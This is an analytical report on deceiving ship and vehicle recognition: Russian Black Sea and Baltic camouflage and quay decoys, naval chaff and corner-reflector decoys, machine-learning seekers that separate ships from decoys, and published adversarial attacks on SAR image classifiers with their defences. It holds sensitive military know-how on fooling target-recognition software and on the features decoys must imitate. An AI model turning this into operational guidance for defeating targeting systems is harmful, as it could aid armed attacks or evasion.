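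Bekers and colleagues ran a small test of whether dazzle paint makes ships harder for software to recognise. They trained a program on 132 pictures of ships, then tested it on computer renderings of two ships with and without dazzle. In bright weather it recognised 72% of the plain ships and 56% of the painted ones. In fog the gap disappeared. The test used only about 20 images of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance. The training pictures also included renderings of the two ships without dazzle but not with it, and an opponent who added painted ships to them could probably recover much of the loss.

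### Dark bows and sterns

The Black Sea Fleet's paint scheme is simpler than dazzle, with a dark bow and stern and a light middle. *New Technology Sees Through Russian Attempt to Hide Ships from Ukraine* dates the first report to 22 June 2023, when Naval News described the scheme on the frigate *Admiral Essen*. The fleet's flagship, the frigate *Admiral Makarov*, soon had a version that also blacked out the helicopter deck. Naval News listed five other painted ships: three Buyan-M missile corvettes, a minesweeper and an anti-submarine corvette. Sky News compared old and new photographs and concluded that the navy had painted five ships, including both frigates, between 26 May and 4 July. Those dates are approximate because they are when the pictures appeared online.

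The published explanations are guesses by outsiders. The British Ministry of Defence thought the paint was meant to make the ships look smaller and so less worth attacking. Analysts who spoke to Sky News called it a new form of dazzle that might distract the operators of Ukrainian sea drones, the small uncrewed boats that carry explosives. Naval News disagreed with the comparison because dazzle was meant to confuse observers about distance, speed and heading, while this paint disguises length and shape. That seems right, since an attacker doesn't need to estimate the course of a ship tied to a pier.

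A satellite analyst often identifies a ship by measuring it. If dark paint hides 15 metres at each end of a 125-metre frigate against dark water, the visible part measures 95 metres, which suggests a smaller class of ship. An analyst with time would look for the rest of the hull, its shadow and the positions of its guns and masts, and compare the picture with older ones. Naval News thought the paint was unlikely to fool such an analyst but would slow the work, particularly when someone has to account for a whole fleet.

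It also suggested that software for working out a vessel's length and shape might be easier to fool than a human. This is plausible, but there seems to be no public test of it. The scheme is also much cruder than the patterns researchers compute to make neural networks fail.

The paint could affect a sea drone's operator most at night, when the video image, taken from close to the water, is poor. Even then, the operator would probably still see the ship but misjudge its size.

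### SATIM's software and the radar image

In July 2023 the Polish company SATIM showed Naval News its software's analysis of a radar image of Sevastopol from a satellite owned by the American company Umbra. The software labelled the classes of the warships in port, including ships that other sources had shown had the new paint. People find it difficult to tell warship classes apart in radar images, because the ships look blurred and two classes can look almost the same.

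The camouflage was ineffective mainly because the images came from radar, although Naval News credited artificial intelligence with helping to see through it. Ordinary paint changes how a hull reflects visible light but has little effect on its radar echo, which depends mainly on the hull's shape and material, so the image that reached the software showed hardly any camouflage. The software's role was to tell similar ships apart, which it would have had to do even without the camouflage.

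The accuracy of SATIM's software is hard to judge. Naval News put it at over 90%, and *Polish firm’s AI Identifies Camouflaged Russian Ships in Ukraine* (2023) repeated the figure, but SATIM published no error rates with this demonstration. A single percentage also doesn't show how many of the ships labelled as frigates really are frigates, which is what a planner would most want to know. Suppose the software is right nine times in ten and examines 30 ships, two of which are frigates like the *Makarov*. It would misidentify about three of the other 28. Most of the frigates on its list would be false if it labelled all three as frigates, but every one would be real if it labelled none of them as frigates.

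The company was still using the same figure two years later. *AI powered SAR imagery analysis tool launched by SATIM and ICEYE* (Schreiber, 2025) reports accuracy above 90% for a product that identifies vessels, aircraft and vehicles.

The demonstration also involved no attempt to deceive the radar itself. Russia had tried this in 2022, when it placed barges with radar reflectors near ports and bridges to disrupt satellite images. Naval News writes that observers generally agree the attempt failed, and that the navy gave it up. Electronic interference is a more serious limit on radar imaging. Naval News' *Russia’s Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* (2023) describes traces of Russian electronic warfare in radar satellite images of the area. Such interference can spoil part of an image, but an analyst who sees the traces at least knows something is wrong.

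### Silhouettes on the quay and a submarine that never sailed

The navy also painted the outlines of vessels on quays. The most elaborate example was at Novorossiysk, the Russian port to which the fleet had moved many of its ships. Someone painted the silhouette of a submarine on a pier where Kilo-class submarines regularly moored, and built a structure resembling its conning tower. The British Ministry of Defence published a satellite picture of it beside a real submarine on 20 March 2024. The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier* reports that it was visible in commercial satellite images from as early as the end of February.

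The ministry thought the silhouettes were probably meant to confuse drone operators. The War Zone doubted this, because the drones Ukraine was then known to use at such distances flew to fixed coordinates and had no operator watching a camera feed. However, the silhouettes might have fooled saboteurs flying small drones from nearby, at night or in a hurry.

The War Zone thought the imitation was more likely meant to confuse image-matching guidance. A missile with this guidance carries a stored picture of its target, compares it with its camera's view in the last part of its flight, and steers towards the best match. A painted submarine close to a real one could offer a second possible match. The British and French missiles that Ukraine used, Storm Shadow and SCALP, have an infrared camera for this stage, and the land-attack version of Ukraine's Neptune reportedly does too. An infrared camera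 records heat, and flat paint may be almost the same temperature as the concrete around it. The built conning tower makes the imitation more convincing because the tower has height and sides.

This explanation fits the object better than the ministry's, but it is also a guess. Nobody has publicly shown that the painted submarine drew a missile. The table lists which observers each measure could plausibly fool, based on how the sensors work, not on trials.

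| Measure | Drone operator | Satellite analyst | Image-matching guidance | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark bow and stern | Possibly, about the ship's size | Slowed, but unlikely to be fooled given time | Possibly, if the stored picture shows the old paint | No |
| Flat silhouette on a quay | Possibly, at night or in a hurry | Unlikely | Doubtful with an infrared camera | No |
| Painted submarine with built tower | Possibly | Unlikely | More plausible than for a flat silhouette | At most the tower |

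The analyst's main advantage is being able to compare pictures taken over time. An apparent submarine that stays in exactly the same place for weeks while others come and go is probably an imitation. Similarly, an anchored tanker whose reported position never drifts is probably sending false data. A missile in its last seconds can't make such a comparison unless its planners supplied earlier pictures.

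### Painted aircraft and tyres on wings

Russian air bases used similar methods. The British ministry counted aircraft silhouettes at nine of them, along with dummy aircraft. Crews also laid car tyres on the wings of real bombers.

Analysts told Sky News that the tyres might protect the aircraft from nearby explosions. The tyres may instead have been meant to confuse computer vision. Software that recognises aircraft from above relies heavily on the clean outline of the wings and fuselage, and rows of dark circles interrupt that outline. A model trained only on bare aircraft might therefore miss a bomber that any person would recognise.

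The ministry's own description supports reading the tyres as either camouflage or protection. Ukrainska Pravda's *UK Defence Intelligence reports on Russia's failed attempts to disguise aircraft* (2024) lists them among the methods of camouflage. Forces News' *Pretend planes and silhouettes of subs*, reporting the same update, describes the tyres on real aircraft as an attempt to protect them and says that the dummies had tyres too. A dummy doesn't need protection, so its tyres were more likely there because real aircraft had them and a bare dummy would have stood out.

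If the tyres on bombers were meant to deceive software, they probably didn't work for long. Tyre-covered bombers appeared in many public satellite images, and a developer could add those images to the training data. Crews would then have needed a different covering.

### Strikes on Novorossiysk in 2025 and 2026

In its March 2024 update, the British ministry judged that these techniques were unlikely to bring "any significant reduction in losses". Ukraine's later attacks on Novorossiysk are consistent with that judgement.

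| Date | Weapons | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2025 | Underwater drone | A Kilo-class submarine probably badly damaged; Russia denied it |
| 2 March 2026 | Drones and missiles | A fire on *Admiral Essen* for about 18 hours |
| 6 April 2026 | Drones | Hits on *Essen*'s bow and around *Makarov*'s missile launchers |
| 23 May 2026 | Drones | An attack on *Essen*'s side at the waterline |
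| 12 August 2026 | Drones, cruise missiles and sea drones | Hits on four ships, including both frigates |
| 9 September 2026 | Cruise missiles and drones | Hits on both frigates and a Buyan-M corvette |

The evidence for the first of these is disputed. Reuters (2025) confirmed from the layout of the port that the Ukrainian video of the explosion showed Novorossiysk, while the Black Sea Fleet said that none of its vessels was damaged. According to Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 20 December 2025* (2025), the submarine probably could no longer sail under its own power. It was still in the same position on 18 December, and other ships had left the port as a precaution. Whatever the damage, the imitation submarine on the pier was useless against this attack because an underwater drone approaches from where the painting cannot be seen.

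PLITKA's *The Novorossiysk Trap*, by Ukrainian analysts who work from satellite images and other public sources, gives the most detailed account of the strikes from March to August 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *Zmasowany atak na główny przyczółek rosyjskiej floty* (2026), a Polish report, also counts four damaged warships in August and adds that satellite images suggest there may have been more. The evidence for the September strike is a Ukrainian announcement and satellite images that, according to Gossrow's *Long Neptune Strike* (2026), show moderate to severe damage to the front of both frigates.

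Analysts told the two almost identical frigates apart in satellite images by the colour of their radomes, the domes that cover radar antennas. *Essen*'s were white and *Makarov*'s grey, so colour can help to identify a ship as well as disguise it. PLITKA also reproduces a frame from a strike drone's camera in May, good enough to aim by at night, with a targeting mark over a frigate at its pier. By then at least some of the attacking drones were using cameras, which The War Zone had not anticipated in its 2024 argument.

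Gossrow notes that the fleet's ships had also changed places since the August attack, probably to make targeting harder. The September missiles still hit both frigates. Moving ships makes more sense than painting them against a weapon that flies to a chosen berth, but it works only if the ships move after the attacker's last satellite picture.

None of this measures how well the paint works. Naval News reported in 2023 that *Essen* had lost some or all of its dark paint, and it is unclear whether either frigate still wore the scheme in 2026. The navy also painted some of its most valuable missile ships, which Ukraine had the most reason to attack, so a high rate of hits on them would be weak evidence that the paint failed. The American 1% figure from 1918 has the same problem in the opposite direction, and judging either would require the loss rate of similar ships without camouflage paint.

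The fleet is still dangerous. *The Battered Russian Black Sea Fleet* (Axe, 2026) reports that 20 of its 60 large ships have been sunk or damaged, but that as many as three of its warships fired 22 cruise missiles at Ukraine on 20 November. Some of the newer protection at Novorossiysk is physical and can work even when the attacker has recognised the submarine. *Ukraine-Krieg aktuell*, a German report from 2026, describes satellite images of metal cages on the conning towers of at least three submarines there.

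### The paint spreads to the Baltic

In 2026 the Russian navy began painting ships in the Baltic too. Safronov's *Russians Painted Houses on Project 1331-M Ships to Protect Against Drones* (2026) describes small anti-submarine ships at Kronstadt, the naval base near St Petersburg, with houses painted on their sides. According to Teraz.sk's *Zverejnili fotografiu ruskej vojnovej lode s netradičnou kamuflážou* (2026), the new paint followed Ukrainian drone attacks that sank a patrol ship near St Petersburg in March and damaged the corvette *Boikiy* at Kronstadt in June. The *Boikiy* had broadcast a generic identity in the English Channel a year earlier.

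Painted houses could only work when the ship was seen from a low angle in front of a town. From above, a drone or satellite would see an ordinary deck. In November, photographs showed a different scheme on the corvette *Odintsovo* and a minesweeper at Baltiysk, near Kaliningrad. InternetUA's *У РФ помітили два військові кораблі, які розфарбували в оманливий камуфляж* (2026) describes contrasting geometric shapes, which are much closer to the dazzle camouflage of 1917. Both ships also carried anti-drone nets.

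## Decoys against missiles and torpedoes

Crews use decoys against missiles that home on radar echoes and torpedoes that home on sound, because paint offers no protection from either. A decoy produces a false echo or noise for the weapon to follow. The part of a weapon that senses the target and steers towards it is called the seeker. Engineers have been trying to build seekers that can tell ships from decoys since the 1940s, decades before they used machine learning for it.

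### From bubbles to hovering rockets

Bold, an early underwater decoy, was a canister that German submarines released in the Second World War to produce a cloud of bubbles. Allied sonar pulses bounced off the bubbles, and the operator heard an echo much like a submarine's. But the cloud stayed in one place, so its echo lacked the change in pitch that a moving submarine causes, and experienced operators learned to listen for the difference. A later German decoy, Sieglinde, had a motor so that it could imitate a moving submarine.

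In September 1943 Germany began using a torpedo that steered towards propeller noise. Within weeks Allied escorts were towing noisemakers, which drew torpedoes away but also drowned out the escorts' sonar. Warships still tow acoustic decoys. Many modern torpedoes send out sonar pulses, so a decoy may have to return a believable echo as well as make a believable noise.

The oldest radar decoy is chaff, a cloud of thin reflecting strips. British bombers first used it over Germany in July 1943, and warships now fire it from small launchers to create a second strong echo near the ship. Chaff drifts with the wind and soon disperses, but floating reflectors last longer. Their flat surfaces meet at right angles and send a radar wave back the way it came, so a small float can produce a very strong echo. One American model, in service from 1985 and nicknamed "Rubber Duck", could float for up to three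 hours. Nulka, which Australia and the United States developed together, is a rocket that hovers at a distance from the ship while its transmitter imitates a ship's echo.

Radar decoys work in two ways, which Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) distinguish in *Identification Method for Icosahedron Triangular Trihedral Corner Reflector and Vessels*. While the seeker is still searching, they can add false targets. If five decoys look exactly like the ship, the seeker has one chance in six of picking the ship. Once the seeker is tracking the ship, a nearby decoy can pull it away. A seeker that cannot separate the two echoes measures a direction between them, roughly

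$$\hat\theta = \frac{P_s\,\theta_s + P_d\,\theta_d}{P_s + P_d}$$

where $P_s$ and $P_d$ are the strengths of the ship's and the decoy's echoes, and $\theta_s$ and $\theta_d$ their directions. If the decoy's echo is three times as strong, the measured direction lies three-quarters of the way towards the decoy. This only works if the ship and the decoy are in the right positions, and Wu and colleagues consider false targets during the search more common.

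### Three wars and their evidence

Crews under attack tend to use every defence they have at once, so it is often impossible to say afterwards which one worked.

The clearest case is the October 1973 war. Egyptian boats had sunk the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967 with Soviet-made Styx missiles, and the Israeli navy responded by fitting its own missile boats with chaff and jammers. On 7 October 1973 five of these boats fought five Syrian vessels off Latakia. The Syrians fired Styx missiles, the Israelis used chaff and jamming, and every missile missed. The Israelis then sank all five Syrian vessels. Six Israeli boats sank three of four Egyptian missile boats off Baltim, Egypt, on the night of 8–9 October, without loss. During the war the two Arab navies fired roughly 50 Styx missiles at Israeli boats and hit none.

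If each missile had had even a 10% chance of hitting, and the shots were independent, the chance of 50 misses would have been

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

Historians generally credit the Israeli countermeasures, and the numbers support this view, but they don't separate the effect of chaff from that of jamming. The Israeli boats were also smaller and faster than the *Eilat*, and some of the missiles may have missed for that reason alone.

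The Falklands War of 1982 is harder to interpret. On 4 May two Argentine aircraft fired Exocet missiles at British destroyers. HMS *Glasgow* detected the aircraft's radar, fired chaff and escaped. HMS *Sheffield* fired none, and one missile hit it, killing 20 people. On 25 May Argentine aircraft fired two more Exocets, and the frigate HMS *Ambuscade* launched chaff. The missiles hit and sank the container ship *Atlantic Conveyor*, which had no decoys, and 12 people died. In the usual account, the chaff protected *Ambuscade* by drawing the missiles away, and they flew on and locked onto the next large echo. The order of events fits this account well, but no one could observe what the seekers were tracking, and they may have been following the container ship from the start.

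A torpedo decoy may have worked in the same war. The Argentine submarine *San Luis* fired at British warships in May and hit none. The frigate HMS *Arrow* later recovered its towed decoy damaged, which some accounts attribute to a torpedo. The evidence is weak because the submarine also had trouble with its fire-control equipment and torpedoes, which alone could explain the misses.

On 9 October 2016 Houthi forces in Yemen fired two missiles at the American destroyer USS *Mason* in the Red Sea. The crew launched three interceptors and a Nulka decoy. Both missiles fell into the sea, and American officials could not say whether the ship's defences had brought down the first or it had failed on its own. Six days later the *Mason* reported another attack. The Pentagon at first would not confirm that anyone had fired at the ship, but the Navy later counted five missiles and credited a decoy from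 the destroyer USS *Nitze* with stopping one. Since late 2023 the Houthis have fired many more missiles at ships in the area. Public accounts of the defence mostly describe interceptors, so they provide little evidence of how decoys perform against current seekers.

### Features that are expensive to copy

A decoy has to be small enough to carry and quick to launch. Its designer can easily match the strength of a ship's echo, but not the properties that come from a ship's size and complicated structure. Seeker designers therefore use those properties to tell ships from decoys.

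One of them is length. A radar with fine resolution can divide an echo into slices by distance, which gives a range profile. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026) defines the value of each slice as

$$\text{HRRP}(r_i) = \sum_{j}\sigma(r_i,\phi_j)$$

where $r_i$ is the distance of the slice and $\sigma(r_i,\phi_j)$ is the strength of the echo from that distance at angle $\phi_j$ within the beam. Parts of the ship that reflect strongly appear as peaks. A single reflector has one main peak, while a ship usually has an uneven row of them. The row shortens as the ship turns side-on to the radar, so a model has to learn the profile from many angles.

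Decoy designers responded by placing several reflectors together. According to Fang, Zhang and Hua (2025), in *A Novel EV-ELM-Based Recognition Method for Ship and Corner Reflector Array*, these arrays are difficult to distinguish from ships by range profile. Seeker designers then looked for differences in how the parts reflect. A radar wave vibrates in a particular direction, its polarisation, and four numbers describe how an object returns vertically and horizontally polarised waves. Wu and colleagues give these values for ideal shapes:

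$$S_{\text{three faces}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_{\text{two faces}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

A radar wave bounces three times inside a corner reflector, but only twice where a ship's deck meets its bridge or its hull meets the sea. Only the two-bounce reflection reverses one polarisation relative to the other. A ship returns a mixture of both kinds, along with scattering from its antennas, while corner reflectors return mostly the three-bounce kind. This difference is less useful for telling them apart in rough water, because waves around a reflector add reflections of their own.

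Motion can also help distinguish a ship from floating decoys, because the parts of a ship rock together while separate floats move independently. *Corner Reflector Array Jamming Discrimination Using Multi-Dimensional Micro-Motion Features* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these small movements to tell them apart. A missile has little time to observe its target, however, and Wu and colleagues note that an earlier motion-based method needed time to do so and was sensitive to waves and to the ship's own movement.

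| What the seeker checks | Why a simple decoy fails | How decoy designers can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Movement across the sea | Chaff drifts with the wind | Decoys that move under power |
| Row of peaks in the profile | One reflector has one main peak | Several reflectors together |
| Kind of reflection | Reflectors lack a ship's mixture | Surfaces with electronically controlled reflection |
| Small rocking motions | Separate floats move separately | Expensive, since the floats would have to move as one body |

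Decoy designers can respond to each new check because a decoy has to match only the features the seeker uses. It can look nothing like a ship to a person. Unlike the adversarial examples that researchers compute against a particular model, such a decoy requires only a good guess about what the seeker measures. Once a captured missile or a published paper reveals a feature, that feature becomes less useful for telling ships from decoys. Seeker designers can't solve this by requiring a closer match, because a seeker that rejects every doubtful echo will also reject real ships.

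### Training networks to tell them apart

Wu and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, trained a neural network on simulated radar echoes. The network receives 35 numbers for each slice of the range profile. Three describe the mixture of reflections, and the other 32 describe how the echo's strength changes with polarisation. The network processes the slices both from near to far and from far to near, because a ship may be facing either way.

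The data consisted of 518 simulated examples of one typical ship and of arrays of six reflectors, in moderate and rough seas. The network classified 91.3% of the test examples correctly, against 81.2% and 77.3% for two earlier methods. This result is less impressive given that 154 of the 207 test examples were reflector arrays, so a program that always answered "reflectors" would have scored 74.4%. The network mistook 9 of the 154 arrays for ships, and 9 of the 53 ships (about one in six) for arrays.

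These error rates can be applied to a seeker that faces one ship and five arrays. It would correctly label the ship with probability $44/53 \approx 0.83$, and each array would pass as a ship with probability $9/154 \approx 0.058$. The real ship's expected share of everything labelled "ship" is then about

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 5 \times 0.058} \approx 0.74$$

against one in six without the network. But if a new kind of decoy fooled the network half the time, the share would fall to about 25%. The classifier's value therefore depends heavily on its error rate for unfamiliar decoys, which Wu and colleagues did not measure. They did train the network on moderate seas and test it on rough ones, where it scored 89.2%, but the ship and the type of reflector stayed the same. They also measured a real inflatable reflector on a lake. Its reflections were mostly of the expected kind, though less purely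 so than in the simulation. This supports the simulated physics, but it did not test whether the network could tell a real reflector from a real ship.

Zhu, Wang and Pang (2024), in *An Identification Method of Polarization Modulation for Ship and Combined Corner Reflector*, also tried to distinguish ships from corner-reflector decoys, using the cheap, low-resolution radar that civilian ships carry. Their support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two groups with a boundary, correctly identified between 90.2% and 92.3% of simulated targets. When they removed half of the viewing angles from the training data, accuracy stayed above 85%. This test is useful because no one can record an enemy ship from every direction, but it did not measure performance on types of decoy missing from the training data. Their laboratory measurements used simple metal shapes in place of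 ships and decoys.

In satellite radar images, a decoy has to resemble a ship in two dimensions. *CSBBNet* (2025) describes a detector that uses the bright cross a reflector usually makes in these images. It marks each reflector with a cross-shaped outline, because the usual rectangular box takes in much of the surrounding sea and sometimes the next reflector. Its developers, mostly at Xidian University in China, added simulated reflectors to real satellite scenes to produce 4,093 images with 40,816 reflectors and 7,452 ships.

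The detector found 90.4% of the ships, and 90.4% of its ship labels were correct. The best of four general-purpose detectors found 83.2%, and 88.1% of its ship labels were correct. In one scene, a general-purpose detector labelled a whole array as a single ship. In another, all three rival detectors shown mistook a ship with its own cross-shaped echo for a group of reflectors.

A serious weakness of the data is that all the reflectors were simulated and all the ships were real, so the network may have learned partly to recognise traces of the simulation, which a real reflector would not have. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images and contained the same type of reflector. The developers leave chaff clouds and reflectors with electronically changeable surfaces to future work, and say that public radar data on such reflectors is scarce.

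### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits decoys. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, lists them with camouflage, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or requires them to protect someone, and then betraying that trust. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a non-binding restatement by legal and naval experts, applies this distinction to war at sea. A warship may fly a false flag, but not while launching an attack, and it may never pose as a hospital ship or as a passenger ship carrying civilians. Attacking while pretending to be a neutral or civilian ship, to surrender or to be in distress is perfidy. A float that imitates a frigate's echo is a lawful ruse because a frigate has no special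 protection. A warship may also generally broadcast a merchant ship's identity to slip past an enemy, but it commits perfidy if it attacks under that identity.

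## Attacks on models that read radar images

A decoy presents a radar with a false target. Some researchers instead leave the real object in view and try to make a neural network misclassify it. Nearly all of their published work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, and most of it concerns army vehicles, not ships.

### Why a radar image is not a photograph

A camera records light from every visible part of a surface. A radar image is dominated by the few spots on an object that send the pulse back towards the antenna. At the high frequencies these radars use, the whole echo is close to the sum of the echoes from separate spots, as Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, explain:

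$$E(f,\phi) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i(f,\phi)$$

Here $f$ is the radar frequency, $\phi$ the viewing angle and $N$ the number of spots. A tank therefore looks like a cluster of bright dots, with a dark shadow behind it where the pulse did not reach. The image has no colour, and speckle covers all of it.

Every term in the sum changes with the viewing angle. A corner on the turret may appear bright from one side and be invisible from another, so two images of the same tank can look like different objects. A model has to train on views from many directions to recognise a vehicle type reliably.

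A deceiver has to change the radar echo, which ordinary paint barely does. A new metal object adds its own echo to the others, but that echo also varies with the radar's viewing angle, and the object cannot adjust each pixel separately. The change does not have to be subtle, though. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that people find radar images hard to read, so users probably depend on software and few would notice something odd by eye.

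### Pixels, simulated objects and real ones

The published attacks differ most in what the researchers changed. Many attacks changed only pixels in the finished image, which requires digital access to the data. An intruder with that access could also erase the object, so a small change is useful mainly when a person or a second program checks the image.

Other researchers calculate the echo that a simulated object would produce and add it to a real radar image. This is closer to what an enemy could do with physical access, but its realism depends on the accuracy of the simulation.

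No public experiment seems to have placed a real object in front of a real radar and given the resulting image to a classifier, which would be the strongest test. Lemeire and colleagues, who were still revising their paper in autumn 2026, write that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system. *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition* (Ruan, Cui and Mao, 2024) had already called the existing physical attacks "pseudo-physical", because researchers applied the physics to finished images and not to the process that creates them. Armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them. The Russian barges with radar reflectors in 2022 were real objects in front of real satellites, but public accounts don't describe how a classifier labelled them.

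### The 2022 attack with simulated reflecting points

Peng and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, wanted an attack that resembled something a radar could record. They used MSTAR, a collection of radar images that two American military research agencies made in the 1990s. The images show ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks, armoured carriers, a truck and a bulldozer.

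The team selected 1,000 images that eight neural networks all classified correctly, and added one, two or three simulated reflecting points to each. The attacker knew the network and the exact image. The usual measure of success is the fooling rate:

$$\text{fooling rate} = \frac{\text{images classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it}}{\text{images classified correctly before it}}$$

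Averaged over the eight networks, the fooling rate was 53.7% with one point, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. In one example, the network mistook a rocket launcher for a tank with 97% confidence, so a user could not have relied on low confidence to spot the error. Three-point attacks designed to fool one network fooled another 25.7% of the time on average.

The added points also remained more effective after image cleaning than most pixel changes did. After a filter replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, the three points still fooled the networks 62.7% of the time. The success rate of a standard pixel attack of comparable size fell from 53.8% to 7.6%. Another pixel attack, which manipulates speckle, still succeeded 77% of the time.

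Pixel attacks and attacks that add a simulated object can rank the same networks in opposite orders. At the smallest attack size, the standard pixel attack fooled MobileNetV2 every time, but it fooled AConvNet, a network designed for radar images, only 2.3% of the time. Adding one simulated point fooled MobileNetV2 39.5% of the time and AConvNet 60.4% of the time. A buyer who tested only pixel attacks would have chosen AConvNet, which was easier to fool with an added object.

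The fooling rate counts any wrong answer as a success, even if the network mistakes a T-72 tank for a T-62, another tank that an opponent would also shoot at. It therefore overstates how useful the attacks would be to someone who needs a tank to pass for a truck.

The physical realism was also limited. Lemeire and colleagues note that the method can put points in the vehicle's radar shadow, where a real object would receive no pulse to reflect. Peng and colleagues adjusted each attack to a single image taken from one direction.

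### SAIPAS and the unknown viewing angle

A crew that wants to fool a radar doesn't normally know exactly where the radar will be. Lemeire and colleagues, at Adelaide University with funding from the US Air Force, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the viewing angle. Their attacker knows the classifier and the radar's technical specifications, and can put reflectors on and around the vehicle, but a single arrangement of reflectors has to work from all sides.

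The team simulated the reflectors' echoes and the radar's processing of them, then added the result to MSTAR images. With four reflectors, the average fooling rate against AConvNet was 69.1%, compared with 7.4% for four reflectors placed at random but still covering all sides. With three to eight reflectors, the rate ranged from 40.7% to 82.2%.

The random arrangement is the most useful comparison for a defender because it suggests that metal objects that happen to be near a vehicle rarely confuse the classifier, and that the attack's strength comes from knowing the model. An opponent without the model would have to build the attack against a substitute, and the results of doing so varied widely between pairs of networks. One pair reached 76.9%, but attacks built on most substitutes were less effective, and MobileNetV2 was again the hardest to fool.

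When the attacker knew the angle exactly, the rate rose to as much as 99.2%. The team measured this on the same image it had used to design the attack, as earlier studies of physical attacks had usually done. The drop from 99.2% to 69.1% roughly measures how much those studies gained by assuming a known angle. That assumption is more realistic for satellites, which follow predictable orbits, than for aircraft, which can approach from any direction.

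The radar calculations for a single reflector use a method that agrees well with measurements. The effects of the reflector and vehicle on each other are less certain, because the simulation ignores echoes that bounce between them and cases where the vehicle blocks the radar's view of a reflector. Ignoring this blocking probably makes the attack look more effective from some directions than it would be. The simulation also assumes exact placement and allows positions that would block a vehicle's moving parts or sights. If the vehicle moves relative to its surroundings, the reflectors have to be arranged again.

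Lemeire and colleagues chose not to compare their 69.1% rate with those of earlier physical attacks, because each team simulates the physics differently and an unrealistic simulation can easily produce a high rate. For the same reason, their rate is not an estimate of what would happen in the field.

### Models that rely on the background

Zhang, Qin and colleagues reported in *SRAW-Attack* (January 2026) that radar classifiers depend too heavily on the ground around a vehicle. Their attack changes only pixels, slightly distorting the geometry of the image, mostly outside the vehicle, so that the vehicle keeps its shape.

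A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested its attack on eight networks using MSTAR images. Each network classified at least 96% of the unaltered images correctly. The attack's average fooling rate was 78.6%, compared with 74.1% for the best of eight rival attacks, and its changes were less visible by two of the team's three measures. The attacker had full knowledge of each network.

Zhang and colleagues also produced heat maps of the parts of an image that most influenced a network's answer. In their examples, the background had more influence than the vehicle. They call this "negative robustness", meaning that a network seems resistant to attacks because it relies on the background rather than the target.

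The way MSTAR was made offers a likely explanation. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all the images of a given type show the same physical scene from different angles. A network could therefore learn to recognise the field where the T-62 stood. The images are also very close together. The collection has 299 views of the T-62 at one of its radar elevations, which is one every

$$\frac{360^\circ}{299} \approx 1.2^\circ$$

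Zhang and colleagues randomly split their images three to one between training and testing, so most test images probably had a near-duplicate in the training set. The 98% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model could recognise a T-62 somewhere else.

The heat maps and the attack both suggest that the network relies on the background, but neither isolates the background's effect, because the attack also distorts the vehicle slightly. A more direct test would be to remove the vehicles from the images and count how often the network still names them correctly. If the network does rely on the background, a classifier could fail in unfamiliar terrain even when no one is trying to deceive it, and a deceiver might not need to alter the target.

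Zhang and colleagues say that their distortion would be difficult to produce physically. The attack is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the models than of a threat from an enemy in the field.

### Defences protect against the attack they were built for

Adversarial training works well against the kinds of radar attack used in training. Peng and colleagues trained one copy of AConvNet on simulated reflecting points and another on pixel attacks, then tested each copy against both kinds of attack. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

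| Attack at test time | No defence | Trained on simulated points | Trained on pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One simulated point | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Three simulated points | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| Pixel attack | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training the network on pixel attacks gave it almost no protection against added objects, and training it on added objects made it considerably worse against pixel attacks. Even after training on added objects, it got fewer than half of the images right when that attack used three points, although the training used a weakened version of the attack to save computing time.

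*SRAW-Attack* reports similar results. Adversarial training on ordinary pixel attacks reduced the distortion attack's fooling rate against one network, ResNet, from 81.7% to 63.0%, and the standard pixel attack's from 79.1% to 48.3%.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues used adversarial training on three networks, then attacked them with pixel changes of the same kind and size as in training, but used more steps to find the changes. On MSTAR, Attn-CNN had the highest accuracy without an attack, 97.6%, but fell to 75.7% under attack. Two-Stream fell less, from 94.8% to 83.8%. These are good results against this attack, but the study did not test added objects, and results from Peng and colleagues suggest that protection against pixel changes would not extend to them.

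Another approach changes how the system uses a trained model. Randomised smoothing adds random noise $\eta$ to the image many times and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big)$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $c$ runs over the possible classes. It comes with a mathematical guarantee for changes below a certain size, but that guarantee says nothing about larger changes such as a new object in the scene. It barely affected the distortion attack, which still fooled ResNet 79.7% of the time.

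*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) replaces the random noise used in randomised smoothing with changes of viewpoint. The software generates images of the object as the radar might have seen it from other angles, classifies them all and combines the answers. On MSTAR this resisted both general and radar-specific attacks better than randomised smoothing did, and it improved accuracy on unaltered images. The approach makes sense for attacks that depend on one exact view, but it may help less against an arrangement like the one in *SAIPAS*, which Lemeire and colleagues designed to work from every side.

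### From vehicles to ships

Only two of these six studies tested ships, and neither used a simulated or real object.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Simulated reflecting points | Vehicles |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Simulated reflectors | Vehicles |
| Zhang and colleagues, distortion attack | Pixels | Vehicles |
| *Semantic Smoothing* (defence) | Images altered by several known attacks | Vehicles |
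| Wickramasinghe and colleagues (defence) | Pixels | Vehicles and ships |
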